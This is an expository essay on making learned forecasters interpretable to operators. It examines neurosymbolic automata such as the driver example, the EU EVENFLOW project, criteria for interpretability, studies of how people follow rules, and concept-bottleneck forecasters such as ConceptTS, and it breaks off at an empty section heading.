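# Explaining learned forecasters to human decision makers with symbolic patterns drawn from neural features

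## From sensor readings to a forecast of an event

A learned forecaster is a model trained on past data to predict a future value or event. Hospitals use such models to flag patients whose condition is about to worsen, fleet managers to estimate how long a bus or train will run before it needs repair, and weather services to predict rain a few hours ahead. The operator is the person who receives the forecast and has to act on it, such as a clinician, a plant engineer or a weather forecaster.

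Some forecasters give the operator a reason along with the warning. A neural network turns raw signals into named events, such as "driver tired" or "vehicle stopped", and a readable rule over those events defines the situation to warn of. The designers intend the rule as the explanation. But the named events are themselves outputs of the neural network, so an operator can understand every word of the rule and still not know what in the signal set off the warning.

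### What a bare number leaves open

The electronic Cardiac Arrest Risk Triage score, or eCART, combines a hospital patient's demographics, vital signs and laboratory results into one number for the risk of cardiac arrest, transfer to intensive care or death. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* describes a later version that uses many small decision trees to predict transfer or death within the next 24 hours. In *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*, Pulick, Carey and colleagues (2026) started with 3,995 hospital stays in which the eCART score rose into its top 5%. Reviewers read the charts and found a true deterioration in 2,480 of them, about 62%. The rest were false alarms, such as when a patient's heart rate jumped because the patient got out of bed.

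Someone who sees only the number cannot tell those cases apart, but learning that heart rate alone raised it would at least let them check whether the patient has just stood up. Even a correct alarm doesn't identify the treatment a patient needs. Reviewers judged a rapid infusion of fluid lifesaving for 231 of 622 deteriorating patients at the health system that Pulick and colleagues held back for testing, and a diuretic, which removes fluid, lifesaving for 93.

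Operators in other fields also want more than a number, though their needs vary. *SurvCF(t)* (2026) points out that planners who look after vehicles must decide what to change (the load, the duty cycle, the engine settings) so that a vehicle can finish its mission. A predicted time to failure does not tell them what to change. *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (2025) describes about a year of meetings with the prospective users of a rain model. These forecasters wanted to know how well the model does in each type of rainfall, why it gave a particular output, and how confident it was, but a readable rule can only help explain why it gave that output.

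Doctors also complain about alerts that are wrong or unnecessary, not only about alerts that lack reasons. In *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, 67 trainee doctors found their hospital's sepsis alert or its accompanying advice tool unhelpful. Of these, 74.6% said the tools often fired for patients who clearly did not have sepsis, and 68.7% said the alert was redundant because the right orders were already in place. Giving a reason with each alert might help doctors dismiss the mistaken ones faster, but it would not address the redundant ones.

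### Values, events and complex events

*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes a current forecaster of values, a neural network from Amazon. The network takes in up to 8,192 past readings of a quantity and outputs quantiles for up to 1,024 future steps. A quantile is a level that the future reading has a stated chance of staying below, and here those chances range from 1% to 99%. These quantiles may be all the operator needs for river runoff or an economic indicator.

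But the operator often cares about a situation rather than a quantity. A simple event is a short, low-level occurrence at one moment. *Scaling Online Complex Event Detection with Synthetic Supervision* (2025) ties it to a fixed window of sensor data, which might last seconds for human activity and tens of milliseconds for speech. A complex event is a situation made up of several simple events in a certain order or combination. In the driving examples from *Uncertainty measurement for complex event prediction in safety-critical systems* (2024), a vehicle's speed or an obstacle ahead is a simple event, and an accident is a complex event.

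Recognising a complex event is easier than forecasting it. *Complex Event Forecasting with Prediction Suffix Trees* (Alevizos, Artikis and Paliouras, 2021) gives an example from shipping. A vessel reports speeds of 2, 1, 3, 22, 19 and 27 knots in six successive messages. The complex event is a sudden acceleration: a speed below 5 knots followed by a speed above 20 in the next message. A recognition system reports the event at the fourth message, when it has already happened. A forecasting system has to issue its warning at the third message or earlier, before the reading of 22 exists. The extra time can matter a great deal in credit card fraud, where a recognition system has a few milliseconds to flag a suspicious sequence of transactions. A forecast that the sequence is heading towards fraud leaves more time to act.

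Alevizos and colleagues forecast a complex event by starting from its definition and estimating when the stream will satisfy it. Their system can output the most likely moment, a yes or no for whether the event will occur within a given number of upcoming simple events, or the shortest interval that contains it with a chosen confidence. They also tried forecasting the next simple events and running an ordinary recognition system on the forecast, but this almost always failed to detect any future complex event. Complex events are rare, and the most probable future leaves out rare events. For example, if a vehicle has a 10% chance of going fast at each of the next ten steps, independently, the single most probable future contains no fast step, yet the chance of at least one is about 65%. Quantiles carry more information than a single path, but a separate set for each step still does not determine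 how likely a high reading is to follow a low one, since that depends on how readings at different steps are related.

### The chain from signal to decision

A forecaster of the kind that names its events passes information along a chain:

1. The **signal** is the raw input, such as camera images, a heart-rate trace or the pressure in a pipe.
2. A **neural feature** is a quantity that a neural network computes from the signal and that later steps use. It need not have a name.
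3. A **symbol** is a named true-or-false statement about the input, such as "tired". The network usually supplies a probability for it rather than a plain yes or no.
4. A **pattern** is a rule over symbols and time that defines a complex event.
5. The **forecast** is an estimate of whether, and when, the signal will go on to complete the pattern.
6. The **explanation** is what the operator gets to see of all this, typically the pattern and how much of it has already come true.
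7. The **decision** is the operator's.

Systems built this way are neurosymbolic, meaning they combine a neural network that processes the input with explicit logical rules that operate on the network's output. The rules apply only from the pattern onward, and every earlier step depends on grounding, the link between a symbol and the thing in the world that its name refers to.

Some forecasters with readable rules use recorded events, so there is little doubt about whether a rule's conditions are met. *What Comes Next and Why* (Bauerschmidt, Valera and Vreeken, 2026) describes a method for learning rules that predict the next event in a recorded sequence. One example is roughly that a customer who bought a computer case within the last 43 days and a processor within the last 21 will probably buy a motherboard or a power supply next. The shop's records show whether the customer bought the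 case, but no such record exists for whether a driver in a camera image is tired. A rule that mentions tiredness can be checked only against the network's output.

### The driver automaton

*NeSyA* (Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt, 2024) uses a running example in which each image in a sequence shows a driver and a road. For each image, a neural network assigns a probability to each of three symbols: tired, blocked and fast. The rule is that if the driver is tired or the road is blocked, the driver should not be going fast at the next time step.

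The rule is a symbolic automaton, a set of states joined by transitions. Each transition has a guard, which is a logical formula over the symbols, and the automaton takes the transition when its guard holds. The automaton starts in state 0 and takes one transition per image.

| Current state | Guard | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | neither tired nor blocked | 0 |
| 0 | tired or blocked | 1 |
| 1 | fast | 2 (violation) |
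| 1 | not fast, and tired or blocked | 1 |
| 1 | not fast, not tired, not blocked | 0 |
| 2 | always true | 2 |

Exactly one guard holds in any state, whatever the image shows. Guards also reduce the number of arrows in the automaton. Three symbols allow eight combinations of true and false, and a single arrow labelled "tired or blocked" covers six of them.

Suppose a sequence has three images. The first shows a tired driver going slowly, the second shows a rested driver going slowly on a clear road, and the third shows the same rested driver going fast. The automaton moves from state 0 to state 1 on the first image, returns to state 0 on the second, and stays there on the third. Without the second image, the fast driver directly follows the tired one, so the automaton moves from state 0 to state 1 and then to state 2, which is a violation that no later image can undo.

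Although the rule has only three symbols, an operator could also easily misread the warning as "tired and speeding". If the first image shows a tired driver going fast, the automaton moves only to state 1, because the guards out of state 0 ignore speed. In state 1, speed alone completes the violation, even if the driver now looks awake and the road is clear.

Manginas and colleagues use this automaton to compute the probability that a finished sequence obeyed the rule, counting states 0 and 1 as acceptable final states. They do not use it to forecast. (In a separate experiment, they label each moment in videos of pairs of people as meeting, moving together, or neither.) A forecaster can use the same automaton by treating entry into state 2 as the event to warn of. The violation is one fast image away from state 1 and at least two images away from state 0. The automaton does not specify how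 likely the next image is to be fast, so a forecaster also needs a model of how symbols tend to follow one another, which Alevizos and colleagues learn from past streams.

An operator warned in state 1 might then learn that the driver was tired a moment ago and that going fast now would complete a violation. This explanation is short, readable and correct about the automaton. But in the worked example of Manginas and colleagues, "tired" stands for a network output of 0.8, next to 0.3 for blocked and 0.6 for fast, and the automaton holds no information about what in the image produced the 0.8. In their driving experiment, the network learned its symbols only from labels recording whether each whole sequence fitted the pattern, without labels for which images contained a tired driver.

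### From hand-written patterns to EVENFLOW

Rules are much the oldest part of the chain from sensor readings to forecast. Complex event recognition, also known as complex event processing, developed around streams of business and sensor data. *Design Patterns for Complex Event Processing* (2008) already defines an event pattern as a description of an event's structure and the conditions for detecting it. Usually an analyst writes the patterns and an engine looks for matches. Alevizos and colleagues moved from recognition to forecasting, but a user still writes the pattern, and the ships in their data report speed and position directly as numbers.

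Neurosymbolic learning extended the chain down to raw signals. *Toward Foundation Models for Online Complex Event Detection in CPS-IoT* (2025) trains a neural classifier to detect the simple events and feeds its output to a hand-written state machine. Manginas and colleagues went further and trained the network through the automaton, so that errors in classifying a sequence correct the network that reads the images.

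Their work was part of EVENFLOW, an EU research project that ran from 1 October 2022 to 30 September 2025, according to its page on the European AI-on-demand platform (AIODP's *EVENFLOW*). EVENFLOW aimed to learn the pattern as well. Its official objective, as listed in the EU's database of research projects (CORDIS's *Improving AI to forecast complex events*), was for neural networks to construct features from streams of raw data and for symbolic learning tools to build readable patterns of critical situations from those features.

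The project had three use cases. The first was forecasting how a cancer patient's tumour would progress, using data that AIODP's *EVENFLOW Use Cases* (2023) describes as often incomplete, limited and discontinuous. The second concerned mobile factory robots that haul materials and, according to AIODP, sometimes stall or collide with people and objects; the forecaster would have to run on the robot's own limited computer. The third concerned water pipes, where sensors would measure cracks, leaks, temperature, pressure and flow, and AIODP promised predictions that also "shed light on the reasons behind them". Much of the data was synthetic. CORDIS's *Robust Learning and Reasoning for Complex Event Forecasting*, the project's report for the period to March 2024, describes simulations for the robots and the pipes, and virtual patients generated by a model trained on public cancer databases.

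The project's objective, stated without reservation, is that its forecasters "will be interpretable and scalable, allowing for fully explainable insights", in time for people to act on them. The project's report to March 2024 calls explainable forecasts a "natural byproduct" of the neurosymbolic method, but its list of work done describes only "first steps" towards them. The project's eventual explanation tool, the Reasoning-Based Forecast Interpreter, came from the Greek research centre Demokritos. AIODP's *Reasoning-Based Forecast Interpreter* (2026) lists the tool's intended users as data scientists, explainability researchers, business analysts and compliance officers, but not oncologists or pipe maintenance crews.

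The word "fully" in EVENFLOW's promise needs testing. A readable pattern explains only the step from symbols to forecast. A full explanation also needs symbols that mean what their names suggest and a forecast that actually came from the pattern. To enable decisions, as the objective states, the explanation must also let the operator do better than with the forecast number alone. The objective's basis for all of this is the form of the model.

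## What makes a forecasting rule interpretable

People mean several things by "interpretable", and a forecasting rule can have one of these properties without the others. The designers of EVENFLOW promised interpretable forecasts because their patterns would be symbolic. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates four properties. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense on its own. Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For example, mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a single solution. Post-hoc explanation covers whatever a user learns about a finished model without following its workings, such as from a sentence in plain English or a similar past case.

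Lipton does not count rules as interpretable by nature. An unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

### Five tests for a rule

For a rule to explain a forecast to an operator, it should pass five tests:

1. Vocabulary: the operator knows what the words in the rule mean.
2. Size: the operator can work out the rule's result by hand in the time available.
3. Faithfulness: the system computed the forecast through the rule and not by some other route.
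4. Grounding: each symbol is true when the thing it names is present, and false otherwise.
5. Timing: the operator learns when the event is likely to come, as well as whether it will.

Vocabulary roughly matches Lipton's decomposability, and size roughly matches his simulatability. The driver automaton meets the vocabulary criterion, and it meets the size criterion as long as the operator treats each symbol as a plain yes or no. It also does well on faithfulness, because in the system that Manginas and colleagues built, the automaton computes its result only from the network's symbol probabilities.

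A reader who applies the rule by hand can get a different answer from the system's. In the worked example, the network's outputs for tired, blocked and fast are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6 on the first image, and 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3 on the second. Someone who rounds these to yes or no sees a tired driver going fast, then a tired driver going slowly on a blocked road, and concludes that there was no violation. The system gives a 26% chance of a violation, which is the chance that the first image showed tiredness or a blockage (0.86) times the chance that the second showed speed (0.3). Neither calculation contains an error, but an operator who traced the rule by hand would wonder where the 26% came from.

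A rule can meet the criteria for vocabulary, size and faithfulness and still fail on grounding. Every guard in the driver automaton treats "tired" and "blocked" alike, so a network with those two outputs swapped would give the same results. Training on labels for whole sequences would never correct the swap, and the operator would read that the driver was tired when the road was blocked.

Conversely, a rule can have correctly named symbols that play no part in the forecast. For example, a system might have accurate detectors for all three symbols but make its forecast with a second neural network that works directly from the images. If the designers print the automaton next to that forecast, the operator sees a short rule that did not produce the warning. Leakage is a milder version of this failure, in which the forecast does pass through the named symbols but their exact probabilities carry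 extra information that the names do not express.

Failures of vocabulary and size are easier to spot. If the designers rename the symbols "feature 12", "feature 40" and "feature 7", nobody can read the automaton, although its calculation stays the same. If they instead keep the clear names but extend it to two hundred states, nobody can follow it by hand. The original automaton also fails on timing because it doesn't show how long the driver will stay slow.

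A forecast can pass all five tests and still be unsafe to act on. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. These patients did die less often, because they received more aggressive treatment. A rule such as "asthma lowers the risk" is short, plain and true of the records, but a hospital that used it to decide who needs less care would take away the treatment that had lowered these patients' risk.

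### Testing on people and testing on the model

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposes three kinds of evidence that a model is interpretable, a claim researchers often base on their own impression. The most demanding kind comes from experts using the explanation in the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. As a baseline, researchers should also measure how much explanations written by people help.

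A cheaper kind of evaluation uses lay people and simplified tasks. In forward simulation, participants predict the model's output from an explanation and an input. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what change to the input would alter it. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used multiple-choice questions of both sorts, about a formula's output and about how the formula behaves as one variable changes. *Fiper* (2024) adds a useful question by asking students to identify any conditions in a rule that made no difference to the prediction. Speed is one such condition in state 0 of the driver automaton.

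The easiest kind of evaluation to run uses a stand-in measure, such as the number of conditions in a rule, instead of human subjects. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept such measures once experiments with human subjects have shown that the measures track what people can understand.

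Tests with readers can assess a rule's vocabulary and size, but not its faithfulness, grounding or timing. A participant might predict a rule's output perfectly even if the rule had nothing to do with the model's forecast. Testing faithfulness requires intervening on the model, for instance by switching "tired" off by hand and checking whether the forecast changes as the rule implies. Testing grounding requires images with trustworthy labels for each symbol, and testing timing requires a record of when the events happened.

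How small a rule has to be also depends on its use. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that someone making a decision at the bedside or in a running plant has little time to read, while a scientist may be willing to spend hours on an explanation. They also suspect that experts will prefer a somewhat larger model if it confirms what they already know.

### Interpretable models or explained black boxes

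A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow, because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that adding an explanation afterwards does not solve the problem. An explanation that always matched the model could replace it, so a separate explanation must differ from the model in some cases. If it is wrong in one case in ten, the user cannot tell which one.

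Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful columns such as age and income. In one of Rudin's examples, a short list of if-then rules over age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that some US courts use. Where many different models fit the data about equally well, Rudin expects at least one to be simple.

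In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes the way a model reached its output, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They warn researchers not to ask people to rate faithfulness, because people do not know how the model reached its output and can only rate plausibility. Lipton had earlier described a system in which one model plays a game and a second model, trained on human players' explanations, puts the strategy into words. Those words may sound right without describing how the first model chose its moves.

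Jacovi and Goldberg argue that calling a model interpretable by design is a claim, and that those who make it must support it as they would any other explanation.

Lipton had already raised two difficulties for a position like Rudin's. First, insisting on transparent models to win doctors' trust could hinder better care if opaque models predict better. Second, simple models sometimes need elaborate, hand-built features to catch up. Lipton had found that linear models of medical time series approached the accuracy of recurrent neural networks only with inputs that were hard to interpret. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that some systems need no explanation. People rely on aircraft collision avoidance because engineers have studied the problem thoroughly and validated the systems in real use.

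A neurosymbolic forecaster combines an interpretable model with a black box. The automaton helps calculate the forecast, so Rudin's objection to approximate explanations does not apply to it. The network that reads the images is the black box, and the word "tired" is in effect an explanation of its output. Rudin's evidence on accuracy is also weakest for this network, because an image of a driver does not come with meaningful columns. The case for interpretable models seems much stronger once the symbols exist. A designer who then uses a second black box to produce the forecast, and keeps the rule only to explain it, should at least have to show that this improves the forecasts.

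### What slows readers down

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested decision sets, which are collections of if-then statements. The statements recommended meals or medicines for imaginary aliens so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether changing one observation would change whether it was correct. The team recruited 900 people online and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not get distracted.

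Each extra line in the rules added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each extra concept, a combination of conditions that recurred in the rules, added about six. Part of that gap comes from the study's design, since participants had to work through every concept but could skip lines that did not apply. Contrary to the team's expectation, people were slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules repeated it in full, by about 8 seconds for meals and 13 for medicines.

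None of these kinds of complexity significantly affected accuracy, but the type of question did. Participants made more mistakes when they had to reason about a changed observation, as an operator does when asking how to prevent an event. The team had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so they handled harder tasks mainly by taking longer. Operators who don't have that time might make mistakes instead.

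A symbol such as "tired" is also a named concept, but the operator has no definition of it to check. This is the only reason the operator saves the time that Lage's participants spent on definitions. Familiar names may still help, since Lage and colleagues cite earlier work in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes let people work out a program's result faster.

In an economics experiment reported in *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, Oprea had 275 participants, mostly undergraduates, carry out 14 rules, each equivalent to a small automaton. A typical rule was to type one letter until a certain other letter appeared on the screen, and then switch. Each rule ran for 20 random letters. Participants then stated how much more than $2 they would need to be paid to carry out the rule again instead of earning $2 for typing a single letter repeatedly.

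| Kind of rule | States | Arrows | Extra pay wanted | Time | Participants who erred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in a state with no way out | 2 | 3 | $0.69 | 15 s | 1% |
| Ends in a state with no way out | 4 | 7 | $1.38 | 35 s | 4% |
| Never ends | 4 | 7 | $1.59 | 76 s | 19% |
| Never ends | 4 | 8 | $1.73 | 74 s | 16% |
| Never ends, some states only count | 4 | 8 | $1.23 | 49 s | 7% |
| Never ends, has redundant states | 4 | 8 | $1.79 | 73 s | 9% |
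| The redundant rule, simplified | 2 | 4 | $1.00 | 57 s | 8% |

On average, an extra state raised the price by about $0.24, and an extra arrow by half as much. The driver automaton has three states and six arrows, and it cannot leave state 2 once it gets there, which should make the automaton easier to follow. However, its guards are harder than anything in this experiment, where only two letters could appear at any step.

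Participants found a rule with redundant states as burdensome as a four-state rule that nobody can shorten, even though the redundant rule had an equivalent half its size. Designers should therefore remove redundant states from learned automata before showing them to anyone. Wording also helps, since people followed "until you have seen b three times" much more easily than a chain of states describing the same behaviour.

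Another 54 participants saw all 20 letters at once and had to predict the last response in their heads. This took about 17 seconds longer than typing along and raised the price by $0.30, more than an extra state did. After ten rounds with the same rule, people needed only about two thirds of their original time, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when Oprea changed the letters and kept the structure. Operators may lose the benefit of practice in a similar way when engineers retrain a forecaster and its symbols change.

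Software can do some of this work. In *Complexity and Procedural Choice* (Banovetz and Oprea, 2022), people did a task whose best strategy was moderately complex, and most settled for simpler and often worse ones. When the computer kept track of past events for them, they switched to the complex strategy. Displaying the automaton's current state could help operators in the same way, so the size test should count only the work left to them.

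Asking operators whether they can cope with a rule is less reliable. In *Choosing Complexity* (Gill and Qiao, 2026), 307 students chose between an easier rule and a harder one that paid more if they followed it correctly. By the researchers' estimates, about 75% of the choices gave the student the higher expected pay. In all the others, the student chose the harder rule when the easier one had the higher expected pay.

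### One warning in four languages

Designers can write the driver warning (tired or blocked in one image, fast in the next) in several languages, which differ in what they can express and how much effort they take to read. The estimates of reading effort below are partly extrapolated, because Oprea's participants read only English sentences, not diagrams or formulas.

Writing the warning as a symbolic automaton takes three states and six guards. Automata express order, repetition and alternatives well, and the current state summarizes everything in the past that still matters. They express durations poorly, since an automaton that reads one image per second needs hundreds of states just to count up to a ten-minute limit. The reader also has to keep track of the current state unless the display shows it.

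Signal temporal logic describes how measured quantities behave over time, and engineers who combine software with physical machinery use it widely. Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Stars*, set out its definitions. The simplest formulas compare a signal with a threshold, and three operators add time:

- "Eventually" means that a condition holds at some moment within a stated interval.
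- "Always" means that it holds at every moment within the interval.
- "Until" means that one condition holds up to the moment, somewhere within the interval, when a second condition comes true.

With the network's outputs as signals and 0.5 as the threshold, the driver warning becomes:

```
eventually (0 to end):
    (tired ≥ 0.5 or blocked ≥ 0.5)
    and eventually (1 to 1): fast ≥ 0.5
```

The inner interval, from 1 to 1, means exactly one image later. Intervals make durations easy to write, but readers can easily misread them because an inner interval starts when the outer condition comes true. Ferfoglia and colleagues give the example of a room that reaches 25 degrees within 10 minutes and then stays above 22 degrees for 60 minutes. Checking both conditions can take up to 70 minutes. "Until" is also stricter in these rules than in ordinary English. If a rule requires a driver to stay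 slow until the vehicle stops, and the stop must come within the next ten images, a driver who stays slow but never stops breaks the rule.

The logic also provides a robustness score, which measures how far a signal is from changing the verdict. For a simple condition, the score is the signal minus the threshold. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. "Eventually" takes the highest score in the interval, and "always" takes the lowest. For "until", each moment in the interval gets the smaller of the second condition's score at that moment and the first condition's lowest score up to then. The score for "until" is the highest of these values.

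In the worked example of Manginas and colleagues, "tired or blocked" scores 0.3 on the first image and "fast" scores −0.2 on the second, so the whole warning scores −0.2, meaning that its condition is missed by a margin of 0.2. The automaton converts the same outputs into a 26% chance of a violation. An operator could easily mistake the margin for a probability, and the score is even harder to interpret when a formula mixes units, such as knots and degrees.

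The event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, describes what starts and stops a condition. Such a condition is called a fluent, and it persists from the step after something initiates it until something terminates it. Here the fluent is "caution":

```
tired or blocked at time T          initiates caution
neither tired nor blocked at time T terminates caution
caution holds and fast at time T    means a violation at T
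```

"Caution" plays the same role as state 1 of the automaton. If a fleet manager decides that caution should last until the driver has taken a break, only the second line has to change. Ten fluents can track ten independent yes-or-no conditions, whereas a single automaton needs 1,024 states to do so. But the reader has to remember that fluents persist by default. To find out whether caution holds now, the reader has to find the last line that initiated it and check that nothing has terminated it since.

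A plain if-then rule with a time window is the easiest to read:

```
if tired or blocked, expect a violation within the next 3 images
```

The if-then rule is already a forecast with a rough time attached, although it doesn't define a violation and needs a track record to show how often it comes true. The other three versions define a violation, but a system needs something more to forecast one. Alevizos and colleagues describe older methods that look for sets of events that often precede a rare event within a window, and object that these methods usually handle only simple patterns. A set also loses the order of events. An operator who reads "tired and fast within the last 3 images" cannot tell which came first, and in the driver rule the order can determine whether there was a violation.

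## Forecasters built around named concepts

In a concept bottleneck, designers choose a list of named quantities, or concepts, and train a network to predict these first and then compute its final answer from them alone. A yes-or-no concept such as "the air is calm" can serve as a symbol in a rule. Koh and colleagues set out the standard version of this design in 2020 for images, where a network might predict that a bird has black wings and use that to identify the species.

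### From measurements to concepts to a forecast

For time series, an encoder network condenses a window of measurements into internal numbers. A scoring unit for each concept uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the concept holds. The last stage, called the head or decoder, computes the forecast from these probabilities.

Suppose the head forecasts pollution as 40 + 60 × calm − 30 × rainy. With scores of 0.8 for calm and 0.1 for rainy, the forecast is 85. An operator who knows that a strong wind is coming can set calm to 0, which lowers the forecast to 37. The operator could not correct the forecast this way if the model only printed a reason for it.

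*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to train such a model. Designers can train the encoder and the head separately, each on correct concept labels. They can train the encoder first and then fit the head to its scores. Or they can train both at once, minimising the forecast error plus λ times the concept error, where λ is a weight they choose. When λ is small, improving the forecast reduces this total more than keeping the "calm" score an accurate measure of calm.

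A short list of yes-or-no concepts rarely holds everything a good forecast needs, so accuracy suffers. Concept embedding models, which date from 2022, give each concept a pair of learned vectors in place of a single score. For every input, the network computes one vector for the concept being present and another for its being absent, and the score p mixes them:

```
concept vector = p × (present vector) + (1 − p) × (absent vector)
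```

An operator can still intervene by setting p to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. But the head now receives perhaps 16 numbers per concept. The network computes these from each input, so they can carry anything about the input that helps the forecast. Parisini and colleagues point to a test on bird photographs in which removing up to 90% of the concepts left accuracy essentially the same, so the model was probably getting much of its information some other way.

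### How ConceptTS makes its concepts

Someone also has to define the concepts and label thousands of examples. *ConceptTS* (Jiang, Chen and Liu, 2026) uses a large language model for both tasks. The system forecasts PM2.5, the concentration of particles up to 2.5 micrometres across, at air-quality stations in Beijing. It uses 96 hours of hourly readings to forecast the next 96 hours. In the main setting, it also receives the next 96 hours of data for all the other variables, which are five weather variables and five other pollutants.

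1. Software summarises each training window in statistics such as means, ranges and slopes, and groups similar windows together.
2. The language model receives these summaries with a description of the task. It returns a list of concepts, each with a name, a one-line description and a short Python function that computes true or false from the statistics.
3. Software runs the functions over the training data to produce the labels, and drops concepts that are true too rarely or too often to be useful.
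4. The encoder, the scoring units and the decoder train together, on the labels and the pollution readings at once.

The language model is used once, and the finished forecaster runs without it. The language model is instructed not to mention PM2.5 in any concept about the forecast period, since that would reveal the answer.

In the main ConceptTS experiments, the forecast period consists of 24 four-hour blocks. The model uses 20 concepts for the past 96 hours, 50 for each block and 20 for the forecast period as a whole, so a curve of 96 values can depend on up to 1,240 scores. The case study sensibly lists only the five most active concepts of each kind, but an operator could not work through the rest by hand. Although the concepts are readable, the decoder is a neural network, so nobody could follow how it turns scores into a curve even with a much shorter list.

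In ConceptTS, Jiang and colleagues changed the design so that each concept's two vectors stay the same for every input and only p varies. The mixture is then the absent vector plus p times a fixed difference, so it contains exactly as much information about the input as p, which is a single score per concept.

It also has a side channel that takes a few unnamed numbers from the encoder straight to the decoder. These numbers are meant to carry magnitudes that yes-or-no concepts miss. A penalty in training keeps them small.

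No person labelled any of the windows. The "correct" label for "calm" is whatever the generated function returns, based on a wind speed limit that the language model chose. A Beijing meteorologist might not call the same hours calm. But an operator can read the limit in the function, which nobody can do for "tired" in a camera image. The functions use only data that the forecaster already has, so software could run them on each new window and display the exact answers beside the network's scores.

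The network learned some concepts much better than others. Each concept's score is the chance that the network rates a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Concepts about levels, such as cold or humid, often scored above 0.99, while "forecast is warming" scored 0.60 and "pressure is rising" scored 0.67. Jiang and colleagues attribute the low trend scores to the labels, because summary statistics describe the shape of a curve poorly. Operators who want to know what is about to change would presumably care most about trends.

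### Accuracy with and without the side channel

At the station that Jiang and colleagues studied most closely, ConceptTS had an average error of 12.71 micrograms per cubic metre. Three conventional forecasters did slightly better, the best being XGBoost at 12.34, and four did worse. All of them received the actual future readings of the other pollutants, including PM10, which counts every particle up to 10 micrometres and therefore includes PM2.5. Jiang and colleagues justify this by noting that an upstream system may predict such quantities, but real predictions contain errors that these readings did not. When ConceptTS received only past data, its error was 55.59, more than four times as high, and the rival models given the same inputs had similar errors.

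The side channel matters just as much for interpreting the 12.71. Jiang and colleagues trained the model with three penalty strengths, then measured each version's error with the side channel switched off.

| Penalty on the side channel | Error of the full model | Error using concepts alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.71 | 33.07 |
| 0.1 | 13.65 | 18.75 |
| 1.0 | 15.35 | 15.43 |

The model that competes with XGBoost on accuracy has the concepts that forecast worst by themselves. With the strongest penalty, the concepts produce nearly all of the forecast, but the error is about 24% above XGBoost's. The accuracy in the top row and the interpretability in the bottom row therefore belong to two different models. The extra error in the bottom row is modest, at 2.6 micrograms, and looks acceptable for an operator who relies on the explanation.

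Jiang and colleagues also tested each group of concepts by replacing its scores with their averages, which removed the group's information about the particular window. Doing this to the concepts for the four-hour blocks raised the error from 15.04 to 58.24, while doing it to all the concepts about the past raised it by only 0.04. Yet in its worked example, *ConceptTS* highlights a concept about the past, that pollution had fallen as the wind rose, as a relationship that black-box models cannot show the user. The concept was active and its description was accurate, but the test suggests that it made almost no difference to the forecast. An operator can learn what the weather is like from a list of the most active concepts, but not necessarily what moved the prediction.

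A better display would show how changing each concept affects the forecast. Jiang and colleagues tried this by manually raising the score for "calm" from 0 to 1 in two windows, one with clean air and one with heavily polluted air. The forecast rose in both, as it should, because still air lets particles build up.

The approach's accuracy also depends on what is being forecast. On electricity demand in a Chinese province, ConceptTS did worse than all seven models it was compared with, and its error was more than twice that of the best. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to a shift between the training and test data, and to the concepts, which describe short stretches of time, whereas demand follows daily and yearly cycles.

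### Inverted labels and correct labels

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the forecast depends on the concepts by replacing every score in a trained model. The model's error was 15.37 with its own scores, 60.82 with random true-or-false values, and 99.66 with inverted labels, where true and false were swapped. They take this as direct evidence that the decoder relies on the concepts.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The side channel was switched off for this test, and the concept vectors are the same for every input, so the scores were the decoder's only source of information about the weather. Scrambling them was bound to ruin the forecast. Inverting every score also describes impossible conditions, since a block that is neither hot nor cold becomes both. Running the same test on the 12.71 model, with its side channel on, would have shown how much the more accurate version relies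 on its concepts.

Replacing the model's own scores with the correct labels also raised the error, to 23.33, about 50% higher than with the original scores. In an ordinary bottleneck, this correction should reduce the error. Jiang and colleagues explain that the network uses different scores for "very cold" and "somewhat cold", a distinction that true-or-false labels lose.

This explanation is plausible for concepts about levels. If "cold" means an average temperature below some limit, a network's confidence will be low near the limit and high far below it, so its score will tend to follow the temperature. The explanation is less convincing for "forecast is warming", whose score barely tracks its label. Most of what the decoder takes from that score is unlikely to be about warming. Part of the rise may also occur because the decoder was trained on soft scores, few of which were exactly zero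 or one.

Whichever explanation is right, the scores can mislead someone who reads a concept as true or false. Two windows can show the same list of true concepts and get different forecasts. An operator who sees "cold: 0.7", checks the thermometer and corrects the score to 1 may make the forecast worse. The model is trained to output 0.7 when there is a 70% chance that the label is true, but the decoder may use the score as a measure of how cold it is. If it does, the display could simply show the temperature.

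### What else a score can carry

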